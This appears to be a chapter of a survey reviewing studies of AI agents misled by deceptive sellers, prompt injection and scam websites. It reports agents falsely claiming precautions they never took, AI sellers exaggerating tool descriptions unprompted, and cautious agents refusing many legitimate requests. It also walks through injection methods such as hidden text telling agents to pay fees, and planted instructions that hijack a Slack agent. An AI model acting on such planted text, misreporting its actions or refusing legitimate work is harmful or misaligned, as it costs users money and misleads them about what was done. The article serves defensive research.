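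Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toolflation*, had AI sellers write the tool descriptions and used larger models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, as buyers. Ten real tools competed to answer questions about Amazon products, and another ten about Instagram accounts. The researchers first ran every tool on every question to learn which tools could answer which questions. Each seller saw its own tool's actual output, its competitors' descriptions and how often buyers had chosen each tool. The researchers prompted each seller to get its tool chosen more often, without mentioning honesty or exaggeration.

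Sellers running on all five models claimed more and more types of data in their tool descriptions, including some that the tools usually failed to return. With four of the models, the exaggeration was mild and buyers still found capable tools. Gemini 3.8 Flash's final Amazon descriptions each contained an average of 4.7 claims that the seller's own evidence contradicted, compared with at most 0.8 for the other models. The Gemini sellers also copied each other's wording until buyers could no longer tell the tools apart and chose by list position. Their buyers' success rate fell from 89% to about 30% on Amazon, where a random choice would succeed 28% of the time, and from 77% to 40% on Instagram.

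The buyers had less information than most real customers. They saw no reviews, company names or usage figures, and they started each question with no memory of earlier failures. A seller who exaggerated this much in a real market might soon get a bad reputation. Still, the experiment shows that sellers can ruin the information a recommender relies on without anyone telling them to deceive it.

### Who is entitled to make a claim?

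An agent could avoid many of these mistakes by checking whether each claim is true, but often it can't. *Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) proposes checking instead whether the person making the claim is entitled to make it, which is easier. The paper calls this entitlement *standing*.

In one study of coding agents that choose software packages from a public catalogue, a publisher's description of its own package falsely stated that a competitor's package was no longer under development. The publisher used its real name and gave the agent no instructions, so a filter that looks for forged identities or planted commands does not detect the attack. Claude Opus 5 tried to install the attacker's package in 43 of 72 tests, while GPT-5.5 never did. Across thirteen other models, the attack succeeded in 50.7% of decisions.

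Let *s* be the publisher, *u* the subject of the claim and *p* the kind of claim. The rule is

allow the claim if *s* = *u*, or if *s* is an authority on *p*

A publisher may describe its own package, and the catalogue's operator may declare any package obsolete, but a publisher may not declare another publisher's package obsolete. A language model has to find the claims in a description and work out whose package each one is about. The system then only needs to look up who published the description.

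Labelling every description as its publisher's own statement did not stop the attack, which still succeeded in all 72 tests because the agent repeated the label and then relied on the claim anyway. The system has to remove the sentence containing the claim and let the agent choose again. This stopped 130 of 131 attacks that had otherwise succeeded and changed none of 348 honest choices. An attacker who knew about the check could get past it with vague insinuations, but these changed only 1.7% of decisions.

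The rule also removes honest comparisons. One of the ordinary descriptions it flagged said that a package ran faster than a similar one, which could be true and useful to a buyer. Louck and colleagues found that the rule flagged only six of 645 pairs of ordinary listings, but comparisons may be more common in markets where sellers advertise against each other.

A more serious limitation is that the rule lets sellers say anything about themselves. In the restaurant market, it would remove a false report that the health department had closed a named competitor, but not the fake Michelin listing. A platform could tighten the rule for awards by accepting a Michelin listing only from Michelin. That wouldn't help with the exaggerated tool descriptions, because the only way to find out whether a tool returns the data described is to run it.

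## Why do AI agents obey instructions planted in what they read?

A seller who uses prompt injection tries to give the agent orders rather than persuade it with exaggerated claims. In the simulated restaurant market, such orders often worked on three of the models. A restaurant has no authority over a customer's agent, but a language model cannot reliably tell whose words it is reading.

### One sequence of text

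A language model works on a sequence of tokens. From all the tokens so far, it estimates how likely each possible next token is:

P(*t*ₙ₊₁ | *t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₙ)

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the surrounding software picks a likely one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. In an agent, the sequence holds the developer's instructions, the list of tools, the user's request and everything the tools have returned, including web pages that strangers wrote. The formula for the probabilities has no term for who wrote each token or what that person may command. Developers can put markers around outside text and train a model to give the user's words priority. But the markers are also tokens, and the model learns from examples to favor the user's words, a tendency that unfamiliar wording may overcome.

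Suppose a user asks an agent to find a colleague Dora's email address on her website and invite her to the company's messaging service, Slack. The website also contains an instruction for any AI assistant to post "Happy Friday" in the general channel before doing anything else.

1. The software gives the model the user's request and a list of tools for reading web pages, sending invitations and posting messages.
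2. The model outputs a call to the page-reading tool. The software fetches Dora's page and adds its text to the sequence.
3. The sequence now contains a request from the user and another from the page. In the model's training examples, an attempt to carry out a request usually came after it, so a call to the message tool is now a likely continuation.
4. The software checks that the call has the right format and runs it under the user's account. "Happy Friday" appears in the channel under the user's name.
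5. The model sends Dora the invitation, and the user sees a completed task.

The agent couldn't ignore the page, because it needed the address. In some tasks it also has to do what a stranger's text says, for instance when a user asks it to pay a bill and the bill specifies the amount and the account. *AgentDyn*, a newer test that *StepGuard* (2026) describes, includes helpful instructions from third parties. In *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose that every action should trace back to an instruction from the authenticated user, who may delegate some authority to a document. By that standard, whether the agent should obey "send $80 to this account" depends on what the user asked for, not on how the instruction is worded.

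### From a translation prank to planted web pages

The term "prompt injection" comes from the software developer Simon Willison's *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). The day before, Riley Goodside had asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to translate some text into French. The text contained an instruction to ignore those directions and output a joke phrase, and the model followed it, even when Goodside warned that the text might contain a trick. Willison pointed out that developers were already building products by joining their own instructions to whatever a user typed. Three days later, a recruitment company released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, and users quickly got it to post absurd threats.

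Some people suggested having a second model check for injections, but Willison gave an example in which the planted text also told the checker to report nothing wrong. In *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), he wrote that he knew how to beat many other kinds of attack but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection".

In these early cases, the attacker typed the text directly into the system. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the text arrives through a web page or document. They showed that the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's browser would follow instructions on the page a user was viewing, even if the user couldn't see them. An attacker could also email the text to someone whose assistant reads their inbox, or plant a short instruction that makes the model fetch a longer one from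 elsewhere. If the assistant can also send email, the planted text could spread much like a computer worm, by making the assistant forward copies to the user's contacts.

Indirect injection gives an attacker access to other people's accounts without a password. It also requires less skill than most attacks on image classifiers, since the attacker writes ordinary sentences and needs no gradient or copy of the model.

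### Why the cure for SQL injection doesn't carry over

Willison chose the name because of *SQL injection*, an older attack on databases. Programs use the language SQL to give commands to a database. A carelessly written website might insert whatever a visitor types as a username directly into a command. The visitor can then type a "username" that ends the intended command and adds another, such as one to delete the list of users.

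Programmers prevent this with *parameterised queries*. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it, and supplies the username separately. The database treats whatever fills the blank as a value, so it doesn't run a username that looks like a command. Willison hoped in 2022 that language models would offer something similar, with one input for instructions and another for data. One GPT-3 model already had two separate inputs, but text in the data input could still take control of the model. By April 2023, he thought such a separation would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the model designs of the time.

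The UK's National Cyber Security Centre gave a similar reason in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director there, argues that comparing the two attacks is dangerous because it suggests that prompt injection can be fixed completely. A database engine executes commands and stores or uses data, but a language model only predicts the next token, with no built-in distinction between the two. Training a model to favour instructions over data, or marking which text is data, adds that distinction to a technology that doesn't have it. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection as completely as programmers can prevent SQL injection.

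He compares an agent instead to a *confused deputy*, a program that an attacker can trick into using authority the attacker lacks. Engineers can correct an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises assuming that an attacker might gain control of every tool the agent can use, and not using a language model where that risk is unacceptable. He also warns that the history of SQL injection may repeat itself. Those attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already depended on databases, and it took a decade of breaches before safer methods became standard.

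This argument explains why developers can't guarantee that an agent will resist planted instructions, but we can't use it to predict how often an attack will work. People also receive information and instructions in the same language, and most office workers would not post "Happy Friday" because a web page told them to. A model could learn to be similarly hard to misdirect without a formal boundary between information and instructions. Experiments have to measure how far models have learned this.

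### AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is one of the most widely used benchmarks. It has four simulated environments, each with realistic user tasks and a set of goals that an attacker might have. Each test pairs a user task with an attacker's goal from the same environment, and the benchmark includes every such pair. The agent receives the task, and something it will read contains a planted instruction aimed at the attacker's goal.

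| Environment | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

After each run, ordinary code checks what has changed, for example whether money has left the account. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because a planted instruction that took over the agent might also take over the judge.

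Their main attack presents the attacker's goal as an important job to finish before the user's task. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded in 47.7% of pairs of user task and attacker goal when the message addressed both the model and the user by the right names, and in 45.8% when it used no names. Addressing the user by the wrong name cut the rate to 23.2%, so an attacker who doesn't know the user's name does better to leave it out.

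The attack's success also depended on how much of the tool output the attacker controlled and how much work the goal required. The attack succeeded in 92% of the Slack tests, where planted text made up a large share of that output. It never succeeded at one travel goal, which required the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal details to the attacker. The agent often completed only one of these tasks.

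More capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker models tried to follow the planted instruction but failed. A low attack success rate can therefore mean that the agent is incompetent rather than secure. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most capable model in the test, balanced usefulness and security better than GPT-4o.

AgentDojo has grown to more than 900 pairs, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), so current scores aren't directly comparable with scores from 2024. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models from six providers through the four environments and found that they behaved very differently. A model may also do well because its developer trained it against the 2024 attack, which is public. To allow for this, Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo so that researchers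 could add adaptive attacks.

The number of attempts matters as much as the choice of attack. When Debenedetti and colleagues tried four wordings on each pair and counted a success if any of them worked, the success rate rose by another 10%. The injection scores that developers report for their own models, like the refund desk's fraud score, therefore mean little without the number of attempts allowed. Some developers publish much less than others. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found no safety evaluation or outside testing specific to Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent, although the company had published research on reducing prompt injection.

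### Led astray from a trusted site

AgentDojo's websites and bank accounts are simulated. For *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested commercial agents on the open web. The researchers, at Columbia University and the University of Maryland, invented a luxury refrigerator and built a website for it with a credit card form. They then posted on Reddit, telling readers to complete the user's request on that website. They gave the agents made-up personal data and saved nothing that the agents submitted.

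Anthropic's Computer Use agent, an early system for operating a computer, gave away the card number and address in all ten trials that started from the Reddit post. When the researchers sent it straight to the refrigerator's website, it refused all ten times. They also got agents to download a file from a deliberately suspicious site and to send fraudulent emails from the user's own account. The simplest posts, with no pictures and hardly any explanation, worked best. The Decoder's *AI agents can be easily tricked into doing stupid things, study says* reports the ten successful attacks but not the ten refusals.

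Li and colleagues conclude that agents trust well-known platforms. They may be right, but their comparison changed two things at once. The agent that started on Reddit saw a familiar site and also read an extra instruction to continue on the next site. Posting the same instruction on an unknown site would have shown which change mattered.

Ten trials is also a small sample. If the true success rate were below about 74%, ten successes in a row would happen less than one time in 20, so the rate was probably high, but not necessarily close to 100%. The researchers took the agent to the post themselves in these trials, so the result doesn't measure how likely an agent is to find it. They chose an obscure product to avoid catching real shoppers.

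### Seven browsers with agents inside

An agent in a user's own browser can do more damage, because the user is already logged in to their email and bank. Browsers use the *same-origin policy*, which dates from 1995, to limit the harm a malicious website can do. The policy prevents code on one site from reading or changing another site's content, even if both are open at once or one is embedded in the other, as an advertisement often is. An agent can bypass this protection because it reads both sites and can copy text from one to the other.

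In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven agentic browsers at the University of Washington in January and February 2026. An attacker can steal data across sites by injection only if the agent reads embedded content from another site, can type into a web page, and follows instructions it finds in what it reads. The table shows which agents did each of these things.

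| Browser agent | Reads embedded content from another site | Types text when the user asks | Types text when the page asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | With permission | With permission |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes, in Auto Browse | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |
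| Brave Leo AI | No | No | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

In the test shown in the last column, the researchers told the agent to do whatever the page instructed. This made the attack easier, yet Gemini, Claude and Comet still refused. Their refusals suggest some progress since the Columbia study, though the different agent and test could also explain the result. Roesner and Kohlbrenner were not trying to write sophisticated injections, and they warn that a better one might succeed.

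Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated data theft in Atlas's Agent Mode, both from an embedded frame to the page around it and the reverse. A malicious advertisement that reads the page around it is the more worrying case, because embedded frames rarely contain secrets on the modern web. OpenAI declined their report, saying it didn't include a complete prompt injection attack. Even if OpenAI is right, the experiment shows that the browser won't stop the theft once an injection works. The protection between sites is then only as strong as the model's resistance to planted text, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner note that OpenAI has acknowledged this resistance can't be perfect.

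Some agents had other risky abilities. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome could read a password that the screen showed only as dots, and Claude could run its own code on any page. Firefox was the safest browser and the most limited. In the University of Washington's announcement, Kohlbrenner said that browser agents "aren't ready for the public". Microsoft, which makes Edge, helped fund the research. The products have since changed. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) cites Anthropic's announcement in August 2026 that Claude in Chrome was generally available.

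An agent can also leak data when nobody is attacking it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarize a page and write the summary in a text box there. If the page embeds another site, the summary may include that site's private content, which the outer page can then read. They tested five browsers and six models and found that data regularly crossed between sites, with and without planted instructions. The agent keeps a history of what it has read, so it may also carry a card number from one site to another that the user visits later.

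### Sites that ask agents for money

Researchers staged all of these attacks, but security companies have found planted instructions on websites that appear to belong to criminals. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* reports cases seen by Palo Alto Networks, and Zscaler described two campaigns in mid-2026. Both companies sell security products, so they have an interest in drawing attention to the threat.

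The first campaign described in Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* used a website disguised as documentation for a software package. The site was filled with search terms to attract agents looking for help with a programming problem. Text hidden from human visitors told agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence, either by card or with about 0.0012 of the cryptocurrency ether. The site repeated this claim in its metadata, which search engines use to interpret a page and which some agents may trust more than ordinary text. Zscaler traced the site to an account on the code-sharing platform GitHub that had ten projects linked to similar sites.

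Zscaler built an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit, then tested it on the site with 26 models, using no real money. Four models paid: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and two older Llama models from Meta. The test shows what could happen when an agent can spend freely, but not how often commercial products would pay, since they may have spending limits or ask the user first. Zscaler doesn't report how many times it ran each model.

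It is also unclear whether the hidden text caused the payments. The site showed human visitors the same demand for a licence fee, so the four models may have fallen for an ordinary scam. Qu and colleagues distinguish between agents that mistake data for a command and agents that are misled by content containing no command, and a defence against one problem may not stop the other. To find out which happened, Zscaler would have had to retest the site without the hidden text.

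The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but SC Media reports that none matched the amount the site requested. Zscaler says the payments were larger and suggests that the attacker may have used the wallet in earlier frauds. The wallet therefore provides no evidence that any agent paid this site, but it doesn't rule that out, because card payments would not appear there. *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, states that the campaigns caused financial losses, but that summary is AI-generated and Zscaler's account doesn't support it.

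A Zscaler researcher told SC Media that the attackers may have kept the price low to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. Like spam, the scam would then rely on volume. If 10,000 agents visited the site and 1% of them paid, the attackers would collect $300 from text they wrote once, and each victim would lose too little to investigate.

The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text told models to rank the fake site first and treat it as the official one. When Zscaler also supplied the real site, none of the 26 models accepted the fake. GPT-5.4 accepted it when Zscaler supplied other web sources but not the real site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it saw the fake site alone. An agent that has to find the official address itself may also see the fake site without the real one, particularly if the attacker has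 pushed the fake site up the search results.

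## Do AI agents fall for scams written for people?

An AI agent can lose its user's money to a scam even when it follows only the user's instructions. Suppose someone asks an agent to buy a television from a website, and the agent pays, but the shop is fake and never sends anything. The page contains only the prices, reviews and checkout button that a scammer designed for human customers, with no hidden text or commands for AI systems. Training the agent to ignore strangers' instructions doesn't help, because the instruction to buy came from the user. The agent has to work out whether the user would still want to pay if they saw the page.

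### Early tests of a shopping browser

In 2025 the security company Guardio tried two ordinary scams on Comet, Perplexity's browser agent. Guardio's *Scamlexity* describes both tests. For one, staff used an AI website builder to make a fake Walmart shop, opened it in Comet and told the agent to buy an Apple Watch. In some runs, Comet filled in the user's saved address and card details and placed the order without asking. In others, it refused or asked the user to complete the checkout.

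For the second test, Guardio posed as an investment manager at the bank Wells Fargo and sent an email from a new ProtonMail address with a link to a real phishing page. Comet marked the email as a task from the bank and opened the link. Engadget's *AI browsers may be the best thing that ever happened to scammers* reports that Comet then entered the username and password itself, but according to Guardio, it prompted the user to enter them and helped fill in the form. The user could still have noticed the wrong web address at that point, but they would not have seen the suspicious sender and might have trusted a page that their own assistant had opened.

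Guardio, which sells a browser extension that detects scams, doesn't report how many runs it made or how many went wrong. Its tests show that a commercial agent could make these mistakes, but not how often.

### Rebuilding 363 scam sites

Measuring how often agents fall for real scam sites is hard because the sites soon disappear and an agent might send real money to criminals. Wu and colleagues therefore rebuilt scam sites on their own computers for the ScamWorld benchmark. They started with 88,009 web addresses that victims, watchdogs and authorities had reported, and recovered 9,152 complete pages, many from web archives. From a varied selection of these, they built 363 working scam sites in 26 languages, including fake shops, investment schemes, rental listings and job offers that charge a fee. They also built 53 legitimate sites in the same way, because an agent can avoid every scam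 by refusing to do anything.

In each test, the agent starts on the site with an ordinary request, such as booking a rental, and can take up to 60 actions. Every scam has a harmful final action, such as confirming a payment or submitting a password, and the site's log records whether the agent took it. The *deception rate* is the share of test scams in which the agent took the harmful action.

Wu and colleagues made sure each site showed some sign of fraud before the final action, because no agent can detect a fraud that shows only after payment. The terms on one rental site stated that a $150 deposit to a private owner would not count towards the rent. About half the original sites already showed such a sign, at least in part, and the researchers added one to the others.

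The first two columns show results from ordinary tasks. For the last two, the researchers asked the agent to look around the site and decide whether it was legitimate or a scam.

| Model | Deception rate | Legitimate tasks completed | Scams identified when asked | Legitimate sites called scams when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% | 94% | 96% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% | 100% | 88% | 0% |
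| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 100% | 100% | 9% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 100% | 99% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 96% | 99% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% | 100% | 98% | 6% |

Luna's low deception rate may partly reflect incompetence, as low scores sometimes did in AgentDojo. In about 10% of its scam tests, Luna neither took the final action nor warned the user, usually because of its own limitations. For the other models, this happened in 1% to 4% of tests.

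Whether agents fell for a scam depended more on what the site requested than on which model they used. Agents went ahead in 28% of the scams that requested a payment, but in only 2% of those that requested credentials, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. The most deceptive fifth of the 363 sites produced 67% of the successful deceptions, while 186 sites fooled no model and 13 fooled all six. The most deceptive sites mostly looked like ordinary businesses asking for an ordinary payment. However, five of the six models put $200 into a scheme that promised an 8,000% return after 450 days and displayed a fake endorsement by Elon Musk.

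Real scams may be harder to detect than these, because their signs of fraud aren't always visible before payment. But the agents started on the scam site, so a deception rate of 20% doesn't mean that one purchase in five goes to a criminal. Most of the six models are their developers' smaller, cheaper versions, and all six ran in the same simple agent program. Wu and colleagues didn't test people on the sites, so the results can't show whether a human shopper would have done better.

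### Why do other tests find more leaks?

An earlier test called Scammer4U gave much worse results. In *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam*, Roy, Halder and colleagues (2026) gave agents a user's personal details and sent the agents to 91 fake websites. When given no advice about privacy, the four models submitted critical data, such as a Social Security number, card number or password, in 54% to 93% of sessions.

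The newer models in ScamWorld may be better at resisting scams. Claude Haiku 4.5 leaked data in 54.5% of Scammer4U sessions, while Haiku 5.5 fell for 18% of the scams in ScamWorld. For Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the figures were 93.1% and 26%. But the sites also differed, so these comparisons can't show how much of the drop came from the newer models.

A third benchmark, *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026), tested an older and a newer OpenAI model on the same sites. It gave agents account details for fictional services and measured whether the agents submitted those details to phishing pages. In one setting, the user supplied a link and told the agent to sign in. In the other, the user asked the agent to sort an inbox that contained a phishing email, without mentioning signing in. The table gives averages over requests with and without safety advice.

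| Model | Leaked when told to sign in | Legitimate sign-ins not done | Leaked while sorting mail | Legitimate requests in mail not done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9% | 13.7% | 1.8% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2% | 6.6% | 1.8% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6% | 0.1% | 9.4% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 45.8% | 12.5% | 14.1% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49.9% | 9.4% | 20.3% | 59.4% |
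| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 44.3% |

ScamWorld's sites fooled GPT-5.6 Luna less often than any other model, but here it leaked data in half the phishing tests when told to sign in, slightly more often than the older GPT-5 mini. Newer models therefore can't fully explain ScamWorld's lower rates.

Scammer4U's higher rates are harder to explain because it counted only leaks of sensitive data, and agents in ScamWorld guarded credentials and card details much more carefully than money. If the two sets of sites were otherwise alike, Scammer4U should have had the lower rates.

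Site design probably matters most. Every ScamWorld site displayed a sign of fraud that the agent could read. In CredLeakBench, a phishing page usually differed from the real one only in its web address or connection, and in half the test conditions the agent did not know the correct address. According to Ahmed and colleagues, agents treat a link from the user or an email as authorised and rarely check it unless prompted. Unlike ScamWorld, Scammer4U had some sites that included prompt injections and others that asked for data over several steps. It also counted the disclosure of a single critical item as a leak. Running the same models on both sets of sites would show how much each difference contributed.

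Both leak tests have a weakness that affects their figures. In CredLeakBench, one of the eight warning signs was an unencrypted connection to a service's correct address. Signing in there is risky, but the page isn't necessarily a scam. Claude Opus 4.8 leaked data in 90.6% of these cases when told to sign in. Without these cases, its overall leak rate would have been about 23% instead of 31.2%.

Roy and colleagues report that their agents leaked nothing on ten legitimate sites that asked for the same data, and conclude that the attacks caused the leaks. But they define a leak as data reaching an attacker, and a legitimate site has no attacker, so the count would be zero even if the agents submitted the data. If the agents didn't submit it, they failed to complete legitimate tasks. Either way, the result doesn't show that the agents could tell legitimate sites from malicious ones.

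*Web Agents Leak Sensitive Data on Simple Scalable Websites*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, suggests that leaks are not specific to one agent program. The study tested twelve models in three such programs on sites with no prompt injections, hidden text or manipulative design. Some leading models gave away private data even when explicitly told not to. Classifiers meant to screen out dangerous pages also struggled to detect the sites.

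### How much does a warning help?

Wu and colleagues repeated their tests on three models after adding one sentence to each request, warning that a site might be a scam and telling the agent to check before paying or giving out details. The deception rate fell by 24 percentage points, and on tasks that involved a payment it fell from 34% to 2%.

The warning also lowered the completion rate for legitimate tasks by 3 percentage points. This estimate is rough because it is based on five failures in 159 runs, four of them with Qwen3.8 Flash. If one purchase in 100 led to a scam site, the warning would prevent about 24 frauds in 10,000 purchases and leave about 300 legitimate purchases unfinished, or about 12 for each fraud prevented. By the cost rule from the refund desk, the warning is worthwhile if a fraud harms the user more than about 12 times as much as an unfinished purchase. That will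 often be true, because the agent can report the problem and the user can buy the item themselves.

Warnings helped less in Scammer4U. Roy and colleagues tried three increasingly strong instructions and counted the sessions in which an agent leaked critical data.

| Instruction to the agent | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 mini | Llama 4 Scout | Gemini 3 Flash | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.0% | 82.3% | 93.1% | 72.7% |
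| One-line privacy reminder | 36.4% | 47.7% | 83.8% | 81.8% | 62.4% |
| Phishing checklist | 19.1% | 38.9% | 81.4% | 68.5% | 51.9% |
| Stop before submitting and consider whether the site is safe | 24.0% | 36.1% | 77.4% | 60.7% | 49.4% |

Before running the tests, Roy and colleagues committed to calling such instructions sufficient if they cut leaks by at least 30 points. The largest reduction across the four models combined was 23.3 points. None of the instructions had much effect on Llama, and Haiku did better with the checklist than with the request to stop and think.

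In CredLeakBench, cautious wording limited leaks but also kept agents from completing many legitimate requests. When the user told GPT-5 mini to sign in but worded the request cautiously, its leak rate fell by 50.5 points and its completion rate for legitimate sign-ins fell by 46.9 points. When the agents were sorting mail, cautious wording kept leaks at or below 3.1% for the five commercial models, but they completed at most 4.2% of the legitimate requests.

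A warned agent in ScamWorld could read the page and find suspicious terms that the legitimate sites didn't have. In CredLeakBench, the honest and dishonest pages might differ only in their addresses, so an agent that didn't know the right address could become safer only by refusing both. Agents did better when Ahmed and colleagues gave them the official address and told them to compare it with the link. GPT-5 mini's leak rate fell from 71.9% to 22.4%, and its completion rate for legitimate sign-ins rose by 23.4 percentage points.

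An agent that refuses a phishing link may leave a real bill unpaid. Ahmed and colleagues tested whether agents that received a phishing email about a genuine task would ignore the link and sign in through the official site instead. GPT-5 mini did this most often, in 27.7% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 leaked nothing in this test but never completed the task.

### Why do agents go ahead?

Agents can usually recognise fraud when asked, so an inability to recognise it doesn't seem to explain why they fall for scams. The agents in ScamWorld identified 97% of the scam sites when asked directly, including 95% of those that had fooled them. 1Password, which sells a password manager, describes the same pattern in its own benchmark. According to Help Net Security's *1Password open sources a benchmark to stop AI agents from leaking credentials*, models that identify phishing pages almost perfectly may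 still complete the scam when they have access to email, a browser and stored passwords.

The direct question is easier than the original task because it suggests that the site might be a scam. Wu and colleagues also examined the agents' answers for 80 sites. Each model pointed to fake reviews, seals or similar decoration on nearly all of them, but named the method of fraud on only 33% to 51%. Some of that decoration appeared only on the scam sites, so an agent could give the right answer without understanding how the site would take the user's money.

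Agents also seldom look for evidence during an ordinary task. The agent opened an About, terms, reviews or contact page in only 13 of the 492 runs in which a scam succeeded. Wu and colleagues gave two models explicit permission to consult other websites, and neither did so in 100 runs.

Some agents noticed a problem and went ahead anyway. In 220 of the 492 runs (45%), the agent mentioned a specific risk before taking the final action. The six models, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3, sometimes described the bad terms accurately and then treated them as an ordinary step. One agent noted that a site charged 200 roubles to release a 100-rouble bonus, then paid the fee. The concern often appeared only in the model's reasoning, so someone monitoring just its messages would have missed it.

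Scammer4U had similar cases. With the strongest instruction in place, agents that expressed suspicion leaked critical data in 35.9% of sessions, compared with 66.1% for those that didn't. These figures imply that agents expressed suspicion in about 55% of sessions. Suspicion went with fewer leaks but didn't reliably prevent them, and it sometimes came too late. Llama 4 Scout made the remark that gave the paper its title after submitting a Social Security number and card details.

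Agents in ScamWorld that expressed concern about the terms but paid anyway usually cited the user's request if they gave a reason. Wu and colleagues found this in 317 of 354 such runs. Some agents treated a spending limit as approval for any fee below it, even one that the user had no reason to expect. If a user says "spend up to $200 on a rental", a $150 deposit is within the limit, but the user has not agreed to lose it. Agents that stopped often said that the same kind of request did not authorise the site's terms, as they did in 1,230 of the 1,700 runs that ended with a warning to the user. On 105 tasks, different models raised the same main concern but made opposite decisions.

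A model's stated reason may not be the real cause of its action. If agents generally treated a budget as consent, they should have paid more often after raising a concern when the request included an explicit budget, but Wu and colleagues found no clear link. The effect of the one-sentence warning is better evidence of why agents paid. In 132 of the runs that went wrong without the warning, the agent had named a risk and paid anyway. With the warning, 130 of these ended in an alert to the user. The warning made clear that the user wanted the agent to check before paying, without giving any information about the site.

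The warning also worked in 146 of the 155 runs where the agent had gone ahead without naming any risk. It may have made those agents look for problems they would otherwise have ignored. Both explanations are probably right for some of the failures. Telling the agents that payments were real and irreversible had almost no overall effect, stopping 77 harmful actions and leading to 61 new ones, so a belief that the money was imaginary doesn't seem to explain why they paid.

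Consent also doesn't explain why agents protected passwords so much better than money. Some users in ScamWorld included a password, code or recovery phrase in their request, but the agents never submitted it to a scam site. Developers may have trained models on many examples of phishing and few of unfair deposits, but none of these studies tested that.

### Scams in conversation

In a message scam, the user may not have requested any payment. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested such scams on agents that managed a simulated user's payments, shopping, travel and other apps. GPT-5.4 played the scammer, posing as someone the user would trust and messaging the agent over many turns. It could not change the agent's instructions or the output of its tools. A typical plan started with a small request, such as $50 for parking, and worked up to a large one, such as a $3,000 deposit for surgery.

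An attack counted as successful if the agent sent money without authorisation or leaked sensitive information. On the Chinese tasks, the success rate ranged from 16.9% against GPT-6 to 84.3% against Qwen3-8B, a small open model. On the English tasks, which He and colleagues did not run on GPT-6, it ranged from 38.8% to 94.4%. The models also ranked differently in the two languages. The success rate against GPT-5.4 was 18.1% in Chinese and 43.1% in English, while the rate against Gemini 3.1 was 52.5% in Chinese and 38.8% in English. The researchers attribute this to language and culture, but they wrote the two sets of tasks separately, so one set may have been harder for some models.

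Many agents judged each request without considering how much they had already sent. They also rarely checked the scammer's story. In the easier tasks, an agent could call a relative who would say there was no emergency. On the Chinese tasks, the 11 models checked an average of 14.5% of the claims they could have checked. DeepSeek-v4 checked the most, at 31.6%, yet attacks on it succeeded 75% of the time. GPT-6 checked only 13.8% and was the hardest to deceive, which suggests it relied on general caution.

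Attacks succeeded much more often in tasks where the agent had no way to check. He and colleagues conclude that the ability to check is the main defence. However, the scammer in those tasks also knew more about the user, including past transactions and medical records, which could explain some of the increase.

Agents sometimes falsely claimed to have taken precautions. Claude Opus 4.6 made 195 false claims about its own actions in the 160 Chinese tasks. He et al. give the example of an agent that reports calling the police without using any tool to do so. A user who read only the conversation might think the agent had dealt with the problem.

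Safety instructions reduced the scams' success rate against GPT-5.4 from 18.1% to 0.6%. But they also increased the share of genuine requests from the user's real contacts that GPT-5.4 refused, from 45% to 55%. The same kind of instructions reduced the scams' success rate against GLM-5 from 61.8% to 36.9%. With them, GLM-5 balanced resisting scams and completing genuine requests better than any other tested model.

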